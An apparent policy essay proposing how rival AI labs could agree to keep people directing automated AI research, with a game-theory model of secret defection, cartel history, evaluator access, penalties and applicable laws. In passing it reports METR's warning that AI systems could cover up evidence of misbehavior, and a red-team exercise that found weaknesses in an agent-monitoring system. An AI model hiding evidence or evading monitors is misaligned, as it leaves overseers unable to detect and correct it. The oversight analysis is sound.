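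A lab could obey a strict speed limit on AI research without any human directing the work. At an imaginary lab, AI agents choose the research questions, run the experiments and accept the results, taking 30 days to build each new model. The lab then waits 90 days before putting the model to work, so it produces a new generation every 120 days.

At the second lab, agents also need 30 days of working time for each generation, but people choose the aims, authorize the main training runs and judge the results. The agents wait a total of 20 days for these decisions, so the lab produces a new generation every 50 days, more than twice as fast as the first lab. The second lab would break a speed limit of one generation every 90 days, while the first would break a rule requiring human direction.

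Anthropic drew much the same distinction in June, when it described possible futures for AI. In one, AI does most of the development work but people "continue to set research directions and judge results". In another, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify their work. Anthropic thought the industry was probably heading into the first. Its conditional offer would slow the move from the first to the second, but includes no promise to keep people setting research directions.

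Amodei's November plan comes closer in one respect because, as Parekh summarizes it, the government or licensed outside testers could block a lab's internal training as well as its releases. The lab would no longer have sole control over whether a training run goes ahead, which is one of the main decisions in AI research. But the testers would be judging whether a model was safe enough, and the lab's AI agents could still choose what to research and how. The testers might also rely on AI for much of their own work.

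The two kinds of rule can help each other, because a waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it joins the work. An agreement could require them to use that time:

> For at least 60 days after training a new frontier model, the lab will not use it to improve future models. Before the wait ends, a named person must decide which research questions the model may work on, who will authorize its main training runs and who will judge the results.

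The first sentence is a speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes. The second would require the lab to have people in charge when the new model starts work on day 61. It would need the same protection against rubber-stamping as any other reserved decision.

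## Whether a lab would gain by breaking the agreement

A lab could sign every clause suggested so far and still let its AI agents run the research in secret. Game theorists use "defection" to mean breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, while the others keep it. Secret defection is the bigger threat, because a lab that defects openly gives its rivals a chance to respond at once. A simple game-theory model can show when a lab would gain from defecting secretly.

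### A model of the temptation to cheat

Suppose the labs decide every quarter whether to keep the agreement. A lab's payoff for the quarter is a single number that covers profit and anything else it cares about, including safety. Five quantities matter:

- **c** is a lab's payoff when every lab complies.
- **d** is its payoff when it alone secretly automates the decisions it promised to leave to people.
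- **p** is its payoff after the agreement has collapsed and every lab automates freely.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight a lab gives to a payoff one quarter later. At δ = 0.95, a payoff of 100 next quarter is worth 95 today.
- **L** is the detection lag, the number of quarters between a breach and its discovery by the other labs.

Labs have a reason to make the agreement if the payoff to each when all of them keep it (c) is larger than the payoff when none do (p). A lab is tempted to cheat if its payoff from breaking the agreement while the others keep it (d) is larger than c.

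A lab that complies forever earns c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A lab that cheats earns d for L quarters. Its rivals then discover the breach and abandon the agreement, so it earns p from then on, for a total of [d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if c ≥ d − δ^L(d − p), which rearranges to:

**δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)**

The top of the fraction is what the cheating lab gains each quarter before it is discovered, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterward. A longer lag before discovery makes the left side smaller, so the agreement holds only if the lag is short enough.

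Take invented payoffs of c = 10, d = 14 and p = 8. The fraction is 4/6, or about 0.67. At δ = 0.95, complying is worth 200 in total. Cheating is worth 182 if the rivals discover it after four quarters, but slightly more than 200 if they take eight. The table gives the longest lag the agreement can survive, for a patient and an impatient lab, and for a modest and a large gain from cheating:

| Payoff from cheating | Patient lab (δ = 0.95) | Impatient lab (δ = 0.8) |
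|---|---|---|
| d = 14 | 7.9 quarters | 1.8 quarters |
| d = 30 | 1.9 quarters | 0.4 quarters |

The shortest of these lags is between five and six weeks, and rivals would be very lucky to discover a hidden research program that quickly.

A δ of 0.95 is equivalent to an interest rate of about 23% a year, and a δ of 0.8 to about 144%. No ordinary cost of borrowing would make a lab that impatient, but a belief that the race will soon be over could, because δ also has to reflect the chance that the race continues into the next quarter. If a patient lab thinks there is a 10% chance each quarter that someone wins the race outright, its δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the longest tolerable lag falls from 7.9 quarters to 2.6.

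### When the cheating lab keeps its lead

The model assumes that a cheating lab loses its advantage once it is caught. This is reasonable for a company that secretly undercuts an agreed price, since its rivals can cut their prices too. But a lab that secretly automated its research would keep the AI models and methods it had developed.

Call the cheating lab's payoff after discovery q instead of p. If q is at least as large as c, the threat of collapse deters nothing, however quickly the rivals discover the breach. Patience doesn't help either, because a patient lab also puts more weight on a lasting lead. The agreement then needs a penalty. If the lab pays it at the moment of discovery, it must be at least:

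**[(q − c) + (d − c)(1 − δ^L)/δ^L]/(1 − δ)**

With q = 12, c = 10, d = 14, δ = 0.95 and a lag of two quarters, the penalty must be about 49, or nearly five quarters of what the lab would earn by complying. About 40 of that offsets the lasting lead, and only about 9 offsets the gains before discovery. Faster detection therefore can't replace a penalty, because even if rivals discovered the breach immediately, they would need to impose a penalty of about 40.

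The calculation also assumes that the rivals always find out. If there were a 50% chance that they never found out, and the lab kept earning 14 forever in that case, the penalty would have to be about 137, or almost 14 quarters of c.

These figures assume the lab's lead is permanent. If its payoff fell back to 8 per year once the cheating was discovered, the threat of the agreement collapsing would be enough to deter it without any penalty. The lead would have to last about ten quarters after discovery for the lab to gain by cheating.

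It is hard to say whether a lead in AI would last that long. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that later companies can benefit from the leader's research and often do better than the first to enter a market, but that the gaps between companies would probably grow if AI development became extremely rapid. Automated research could make development that fast, so the parties should not count on a cheating lab's lead fading by itself. If the lead became overwhelming, even a large penalty might not deter the lab, because someone would still have to enforce it.

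### Five factors that help rivals cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They worried that competition would lead AI companies to spend too little on safety, even if every company would prefer that all of them spent more. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each has a counterpart in the model:

| Factor | What it means for the labs | Quantity in the model |
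|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects its rivals to comply | The chance that a rival complies, which the basic condition takes to be 100% |
| Shared upside | Every lab does well if all comply | High c |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it complies while a rival cheats | A small gap between p and the complying lab's payoff during the lag |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little by cheating on rivals that comply | Low d and q, and a short L |
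| Shared downside | Every lab does badly if none complies | Low p |

Trust and exposure matter because a lab has to decide whether to comply before it knows what its rival will do. Suppose a complying lab earns only 5 a quarter while its rival secretly cheats, and the other numbers are still c = 10, d = 14, p = 8 and δ = 0.95. With a detection lag of four quarters, the lab does better by complying if it thinks its rival is at least 39% likely to comply too. With a lag of seven quarters, that likelihood has to be at least 83%. Seven quarters is within the 7.9-quarter limit, so the agreement could hold if the labs trust each other, but it could still fail without that trust.

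The shared downside depends largely on what a lab believes about the dangers of AI. A lab that expects a free-for-all to be very dangerous might put p at 4, and it would keep the agreement even if detection took almost 18 quarters. A lab that thinks the dangers are remote might put p at 9.5, just below c, and it would keep the agreement only if detection took no more than 2.3 quarters. Evidence about the risks of automated research could therefore improve compliance as much as faster inspection. Askell and colleagues likewise recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as that companies can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do.

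Some of the factors are outside the labs' control. Leading labs have more to gain from cheating when they are close together, because a small advantage can change who is in front. And if progress is very fast, the labs may in effect play the game only once, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish one another. Both conditions seem to apply now, which makes the impatient column of the first table more relevant.

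Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they treat cooperation as all or nothing. In practice, a company may comply partly or break a promise by accident. A rule on human direction is easy to break by accident, for instance when an approver is on leave and an agent goes ahead without approval. If every breach ended the agreement, it would probably not last long. Forgiving some breaches would help, because distrust tends to escalate. Once one lab shows that it trusts another less, the other has reason to respond in the same way.

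### How long price cartels last

Price cartels, in which rival companies agree to keep prices high or output low, provide the best evidence on how long such agreements survive. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up in less than a year and others lasted for decades. In 1990 a cartel in aluminum phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November because one major producer refused to help raise prices.

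The same economists later studied cartels that the US Justice Department had prosecuted since 1961 (Levenstein and Suslow 2015, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*). The 490 cartels with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average.

In the 2006 review's case studies of 19 industries, cheating ended fewer than a tenth of the cartel episodes. The arrival of new competitors ended just over a third, and bargaining problems, such as quarrels over how to share the market, ended about a quarter. Other samples put the combined share for cheating and disagreement at between 24% and 59%, but they don't separate secret breaches from open quarrels.

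This is encouraging, but cheating may have been rare because it was hard to hide, even if the temptation was strong. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels invested heavily in monitoring their members. The samples also aren't random, since prosecutors chose some of the cartels and researchers chose others for their long or interesting histories.

Cartels also seldom responded to cheating as harshly as the model assumes. When US sugar refiners broke their industry's rules, their rivals mostly ignored the breach or matched it. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Cartels that set their own penalties tended to last longer. A proportionate response would suit the labs too, at least for small breaches, because abandoning the agreement hurts the labs that complied as well as the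 one that cheated.

Most differences between labs and price cartels make the labs' agreement more fragile. Cartels do best in markets with moderate growth, because rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new competitors. AI is growing extremely fast. A lab that broke the agreement might also gain a lasting lead, whereas a cartel member that cheats usually gains some sales for a while. Cheating would be much harder to detect too, because labs would have to tell whether a person or an AI agent made a research decision, while cartel members can compare prices and sales figures.

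On the other hand, a price cartel usually has to hide from the authorities and its customers, while labs could publish their agreement and invite outsiders to check compliance. Some of the people who run the labs also believe that breaking it could endanger everyone, a reason to comply that the citric acid producers didn't have. Even so, AI can change a lot in the five years that the average cartel lasts. An agreement signed in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, would only now be that old.

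### The pressures on labs in late 2026

Anthropic's planned share sale has drawn public attention to its finances. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) lists three threats: rivals catching up, collapsing prices and climbing bills. *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* (Weinberg) reports that the company has told potential investors its revenue growth is rapid but slowing, and that some of them expect it will have to restrain its valuation target. A secret research advantage would be especially valuable to a company in this position, which means a higher d.

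Condon (2026) reports in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* that financing costs are also rising for AI companies. Levenstein and Suslow (2015) found that US cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because the members had become less patient. In an earlier study of international cartels, they found that market interest rates had little effect but the financial weakness of individual companies had a clear one. For the labs, a signatory running short of money is probably a bigger worry than a general rise in interest rates.

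In September, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. OpenAI has put off going public, so it may face less pressure from the stock market for now, but private investors can be impatient too. A public listing could also help a lab comply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could put humanity at risk, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. If shareholders later complain about the cost of keeping people in charge, the company can point out that it warned them of the danger before they invested.

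Frequent model releases make long detection lags more damaging. Developers now update frontier models every few months or even weeks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If a lab updated its models every two months, a lag of two quarters would cover three updates. Each could build on secretly automated research and help to produce the next, so d would grow during the lag instead of staying at 14. A sudden improvement might make rivals suspicious, but they would struggle to tell whether it came from a breach or from a good idea.

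Staff who move between labs make breaking the agreement less tempting, because they take knowledge with them, which shortens any lead that a cheating lab gains, and because they may reveal the breach. Some employees already criticize their labs in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because his company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly supported him. A manager who wanted to break the agreement would have to hide the breach from colleagues like these or persuade them that it was justified. But a lab that automates its research needs fewer people, so a breach of this agreement could have very few witnesses.

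Suspicion may be the most immediate problem. Fudan University notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale three days before it conditionally offered to slow down, and released a new leading model, Fable 5, five days after. Altman had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

OpenAI's conduct has also raised doubts. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Altman's friendly social media post in September supporting pacing may have improved relations between the labs, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI will act when others can't observe it. If each lab still puts its rival's chance of complying at 50%, the agreement in the earlier example survives a lag of four quarters but not seven.

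### Developers outside the agreement

New competitors ended more cartels than cheating did in the case studies, so the labs should worry at least as much about developers that never sign as about cheating. The most important of these developers are in China, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models could put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government, according to Axios. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause".

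An agreement on human direction costs less speed than a pause. How long the signatories could afford it depends on the size of their lead and how much slower than the outsiders they become. Amodei has estimated the lead over China at six to twelve months. If the outsiders keep to today's pace, they would catch up after:

| Signatories' pace compared with the outsiders' | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
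|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 5 years | 10 years |
| 25% slower | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50% slower | 1 year | 2 years |

The signatories would presumably want to keep some of their lead. If they led by six months, wanted to keep two and expected the agreement to last two years, they could give up four months of progress in 24, so they could be at most 17% slower than the outsiders. With a twelve-month lead, they could be up to 42% slower.

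A short list of reserved decisions might fit within those limits today, but it might not if AI became so fast that most of a project's time was spent waiting for people. In the earlier example, a project took 10.9 days at the lab that kept people in charge and one day at a fully automated rival, so the first lab was about 90% slower. At that rate, even a twelve-month lead would disappear within about 13 months. The signatories would then have to reserve fewer decisions or persuade the outsiders to join.

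The simple arithmetic may overstate the danger, because developers that are behind can often copy the leaders, and they have less to copy if the leaders slow down. An outsider that had mostly been imitating would therefore slow down somewhat as it caught up, and would need its own research to get ahead. As Fudan University argues, no pause could cover all of the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model, so the agreement could work without most of them.

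Competition from outside the agreement doesn't necessarily make signatories more likely to cheat. If a Chinese developer takes customers from every lab equally, c, d and p all fall by the same amount and the condition for compliance doesn't change. But cheating becomes more attractive if keeping the agreement makes a lab more vulnerable to outside competition than breaking it would. If that competition reduces c from 10 to 9 but leaves d and p unchanged, the longest tolerable lag falls from 7.9 quarters to 3.6.

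Some cartels dealt with new competitors by inviting them to join, and the labs could do the same. An outsider that is only slightly behind might accept, especially if its researchers worry about losing control of AI. One that hopes to overtake the signatories while they wait for human approval has much less reason to sign.

### An exit clause

Labs may refuse to sign an agreement that would still bind them while an outsider overtook them. An exit clause could reassure them by limiting how much they can lose, which Askell and colleagues call low exposure. But if labs can predict when they will be free to leave, the clause could make the agreement collapse long before any lab uses it.

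Suppose everyone expects an outsider to catch up in six quarters and the agreement to end then. With c = 10, d = 14, p = 8, δ = 0.95 and a detection lag of two quarters, a lab that cheats now gains about 7.8 before its rivals find out. It then loses 2 a quarter for the remaining four quarters, which is worth about 6.7 today. The lab therefore gains overall by cheating, although it would lose overall if the agreement had no expected end.

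The rivals can do the same calculation. If they expect everyone to start cheating with six quarters left, the agreement effectively ends at that point, so a lab has a reason to start cheating earlier. Repeating this reasoning could move the start of cheating back to the day the labs signed the agreement. Real companies may not reason that far ahead, but a fixed expiry date would still encourage them to try.

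The labs could reduce this risk by loosening the rules together instead of leaving one by one. With placeholder numbers, the clause might be:

> If an independent assessor finds that a developer outside the agreement is less than two months behind the leading signatory, the limit on computing used without approval will double for every signatory. The decisions reserved for people will stay the same. A lab that wants to leave must give 90 days' notice, comply until the notice period ends, and then let the assessor inspect its records from that period.

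Doubling the ceiling would let agents run more experiments without giving any signatory an advantage over the others. The agreement would continue after the outsider caught up, so a lab that cheated before then would still have something to lose. The signatories would give up some speed to keep people in charge of the most important decisions, and a lab that found this unacceptable could leave.

The inspection after departure is meant to catch a lab that gives its 90 days' notice and starts cheating the same day. Without it, if rivals need two quarters to discover a breach, the lab could leave before anyone noticed. The notice period would also give the other labs time to prepare, which removes most of the benefit of leaving first.

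An independent assessor should decide when an outsider has come close enough, because a signatory that wants looser rules has an incentive to exaggerate the threat. The assessor could download an open-weight model and test it directly. A Chinese lab's unreleased models would be much harder to judge and might be several months ahead of its released ones. If the signatories' lead is only six months, the assessor might have to act on a fairly uncertain estimate.

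## Monitoring the labs and penalizing a breach

An independent assessor can do little without a right to enter the labs and someone to report a breach to. The agreement has to create both, because no existing US law provides for an inspector to check whether people or AI agents direct a lab's research.

### What the agreement would have to provide

Each lab would keep a file on every reserved decision, recording who made it, when, what the agents recommended and what the person read before deciding. It would also log every large training run, so the assessor could look for runs with no matching decision. An outside custodian should hold a copy of these records, because an agent with access to the originals might alter them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehavior, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their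 most sensitive security systems.

The assessor could check a random sample of these files, but sampling works well only against frequent cheating. Suppose a lab records 1,000 reserved decisions in a quarter and the assessor examines 100. If agents secretly made 50 of the decisions, the assessor is more than 99% likely to draw at least one of them. If agents made only one, the chance is 10%, and that decision might have shaped the next model. The assessor should therefore examine every decision about the next model's training and sample the rest.

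Someone other than the assessor should rule on disputes, so that the same people don't both accuse and convict. Rival labs shouldn't rule either, because they would see the accused lab's secrets and gain from its punishment. With placeholder numbers, the clause might be:

The assessor may see any record of a reserved decision within 24 hours and interview any employee in private. The assessor must report a suspected breach within ten days to a standing panel of three people who have no financial interest in any lab. The panel must rule within 30 days. Until it rules, it may order the lab to stop using the disputed model for research.

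The deadlines matter because a cheating lab can benefit for longer if its rivals wait for a ruling before they respond. Ordinary international arbitration often takes around two years, about as long as the 7.9 quarters that even a patient lab would tolerate in the earlier example. But the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading arbitration body, expects its emergency arbitrators to issue an order within 15 days of receiving a case.

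### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An embedded evaluator could watch how people make decisions as well as read the paperwork afterward. In September, Amodei listed three jobs for such evaluators: checking that a lab keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess how it trains its models. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News.

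Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

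Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. In October, METR published a report on a much shorter exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An exercise like that is a good test of a monitoring system, but a lab could follow a rule on human direction for three weeks and drop it afterward.

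Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank can't lawfully remove its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

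A lab that can revoke an evaluator's access could do so before it cheats. An agreement among labs could fix this by treating the removal of an evaluator as a breach. The signatories could also pay into a common fund, and the panel would use the money to hire evaluators, whom it would assign to labs for fixed terms.

Evaluators with legal power and a large staff can still look in the wrong place. In 2012, about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to the New York Times, but none of them sat in the office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. Evaluators at an AI lab would make a similar mistake if they watched the safety team but not the AI agents choosing the next model's training data.

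### METR's assessment of Anthropic as a trial

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which began a month before Amodei's commitment, is the best available test of what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model.

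METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A range that wide would make it hard to prove that a lab had broken a limit on the speed of AI progress. A rule on human direction would raise a narrower question, whether a person made a particular decision, which METR did not investigate.

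The access did reveal a discrepancy that the public could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report said it was plausible that the company's research had more than doubled in speed, while the public version put the acceleration below that. An evaluator who can compare the two versions can catch a lab that sounds more certain in public than in private.

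METR has also criticized its host. In May, it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. This is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, although criticizing an argument is easier than accusing a company of cheating.

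The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. Readers learned that METR had found no strong bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

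A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the missing material on November 27. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026) repeated the company's concern that releasing it would help rival developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is fair, and it would apply more strongly to an agreement with its closest rivals. But the rivals wouldn't need to see the evidence if they trusted the panel's finding. The panel could review everything in confidence and publish its finding in fixed words, such as "complied", "breached" or "could not determine". The lab could redact the reasons but not the finding. Too many findings of "could not determine" should count as a breach, because otherwise a lab could avoid judgment by withholding records.

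The labs would also need to trust the evaluators with their secrets, and an evaluator that works at several rival labs would be a very attractive target for attackers. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Slowness is another weakness. METR published 85 days after it started work, but an impatient lab with a lot to gain would keep the agreement only if its rivals could discover a breach within five or six weeks. Evaluators who stay at the lab could work faster than a team that starts from nothing, if there are enough of them.

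### Auditors and whistleblowers

An outside auditor visits periodically and checks records against a standard. This costs less than keeping a team in every lab. The six companies that signed the White House Accord are supposed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. But each company will choose its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can strongly affect how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some of the plants, the researchers and the state's environmental regulator arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and have some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report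 falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Labs could copy all three changes at little cost.

Whistleblowers may be the only people who notice a breach that leaves no records. A researcher would know if an executive signed whatever the AI agents proposed, even if the files looked perfect. But employees who speak out risk their jobs and shares. After a 2024 scandal over exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity if they criticized the company, OpenAI released former employees from those terms.

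California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A training engineer who reports that an agent chose a research agenda might not meet any of these conditions. IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protections in a law on automated research. In the meantime, the labs could promise not to punish anyone who contacts the evaluator, and could pay rewards for reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

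Embedded evaluators should be the main source of information, because only they can both see the work and demand the records. Whistleblowers can tell them where to look. Auditors add less, but they could check the evaluators' work from time to time.

### How large a penalty could be

If a lab expects a permanent lead from cheating, a fine has to be enormous to deter it. In the earlier example, the penalty was nearly five quarters of what a lab would earn by complying, or about a quarter of the total value of complying. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be about $250 billion. The payoffs were invented, but they give a rough sense of scale:

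| Penalty | Who would impose it | Could it reach $250 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | An arbitrator or a court | Very unlikely, because rivals would have to prove their losses |
| Money held in escrow | An independent bank, on the panel's instructions | Only if each lab had deposited that much |
| Expulsion | The other signatories | No; the lab would keep its models and its lead |
| Publicity | The panel, staff and journalists | Probably not, if customers still want the best model |
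| Refusal of chips or cloud services | Nvidia and the large cloud companies | Possibly, for a lab that rents its computing |

The parties could write a fixed sum for a breach into the contract so that nobody has to prove a loss. US courts generally enforce such a sum only if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm, and refuse if its purpose is to punish. English courts have applied a more flexible test since 2015, asking whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. Labs with a strong interest in one another's compliance might therefore prefer English law.

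Escrow makes a penalty easier to collect because the lab has already handed over the money, but it is expensive. If a $10 billion deposit earned 4% and the lab could have earned 10% by investing the money in its business, the deposit would cost it $600 million a year. A lab could deposit some of its own shares instead, which would tie up no cash and would rise in value if cheating made the company more valuable. Forfeited deposits should go to a charity or a public fund, because rivals would have a reason to make false accusations if they received the money.

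Cutting off chips or cloud services could hurt a lab far more than a fine, but it would hurt some labs much more than others. Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, and SpaceX owns very large data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on other companies' computing. Some suppliers also own stakes in the labs they would have to punish. A cutoff wouldn't disable chips that a lab already owns, and suppliers that jointly refused to serve a lab would face antitrust objections.

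The labs could set a smaller penalty if a lab that broke the agreement also lost the lead it had gained. If agents had secretly directed the development of a model, the panel could order the lab to stop using that model, and everything built with it, until the other signatories caught up. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a similar remedy on Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. It made the company delete models trained on the photos of users it had misled.

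If an order like this removed the whole lead, the penalty needed in the example would fall from about $250 billion to about $43 billion, or a little over 4% of the company's value. A deposit of 5% of its shares would cover that. If the order removed only half the lead, because researchers remembered what they had learned from the model, the penalty would still have to be about $140 billion. Ordering a lab to shelve a model, backed by the deposit, would therefore be the most useful of these remedies.

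### Laws that can enforce a voluntary promise

A law can also penalize a lab for breaking a promise that it didn't have to make. Several laws could do this to some extent, but none requires people to direct AI research:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Does it cover automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Not by name; it covers catastrophic risk from models that a lab uses internally |
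| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not by name |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Partly; companies that sign the code must consider whether a model can automate AI research |
| FTC Act | In force | Usually none until a company breaks an earlier order | Only if a company misleads consumers about it |
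| US securities law | In force | Depends largely on investors' losses | Only if a company misleads investors about it |

SB 53 is the most useful law for an agreement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bans materially false statements about their compliance. If a lab's framework listed the decisions reserved for humans, California's attorney general could sue when the lab let an agent make one of them. The lab could avoid liability by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million limit on penalties is tiny compared with the value of a lead over competitors, so the law would help mainly by establishing the facts in public.

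The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The EU's fines are much larger, and a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Companies use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must consider the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk, but they may still let agents set the research agenda.

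Rules against deception apply to what a company tells people. If labs promised human direction only in a private contract, no consumer or investor would have relied on the promise, so labs should publish it. They should also make it specific, because "humans remain involved" is probably too vague to be false, whereas "an employee approves every training run above $1 million" would be easy to disprove if it were untrue.

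The FTC can collect large sums once a company is under an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order. Its share price rose when the news broke, which suggests investors had expected worse.

Securities law became more relevant when Anthropic went public in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors who bought a company's shares can sue over a false statement in its prospectus, often without proving that the company lied deliberately. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. But a lab's secret breach might raise its share price, and investors would have little to sue over until somebody exposed it.

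A federal law could do more than all of these. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators and speed limits. Under such a law, the labs could not remove the evaluators. Federal legislation has largely stalled so far, according to Stanton, but the new Congress could revive it.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits have instead asked a court to stop further development of the most advanced models. On November 12 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They argue that developing these models is an unfair business practice under California law, and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

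If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five rivals at once, so none would have to act before the others. But private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a general ban on unfairness. The plaintiffs also aren't asking the court to enforce a promise. A narrower claim, that a lab falsely advertised that humans direct its research, would require much less of a judge.

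### What held other industries to their promises

The US chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required every member to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Members reported their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

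*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with nonmembers, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the program's reputation. An agreement among AI labs that lacks penalties would probably have a similar result. The chemical industry's trade association later required members to obtain outside certification.

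The program did have some success. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it cut the rate of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. An explosion is much easier to notice than a slow reduction in pollution, and a lab's failure to keep people in charge would be less visible than either.

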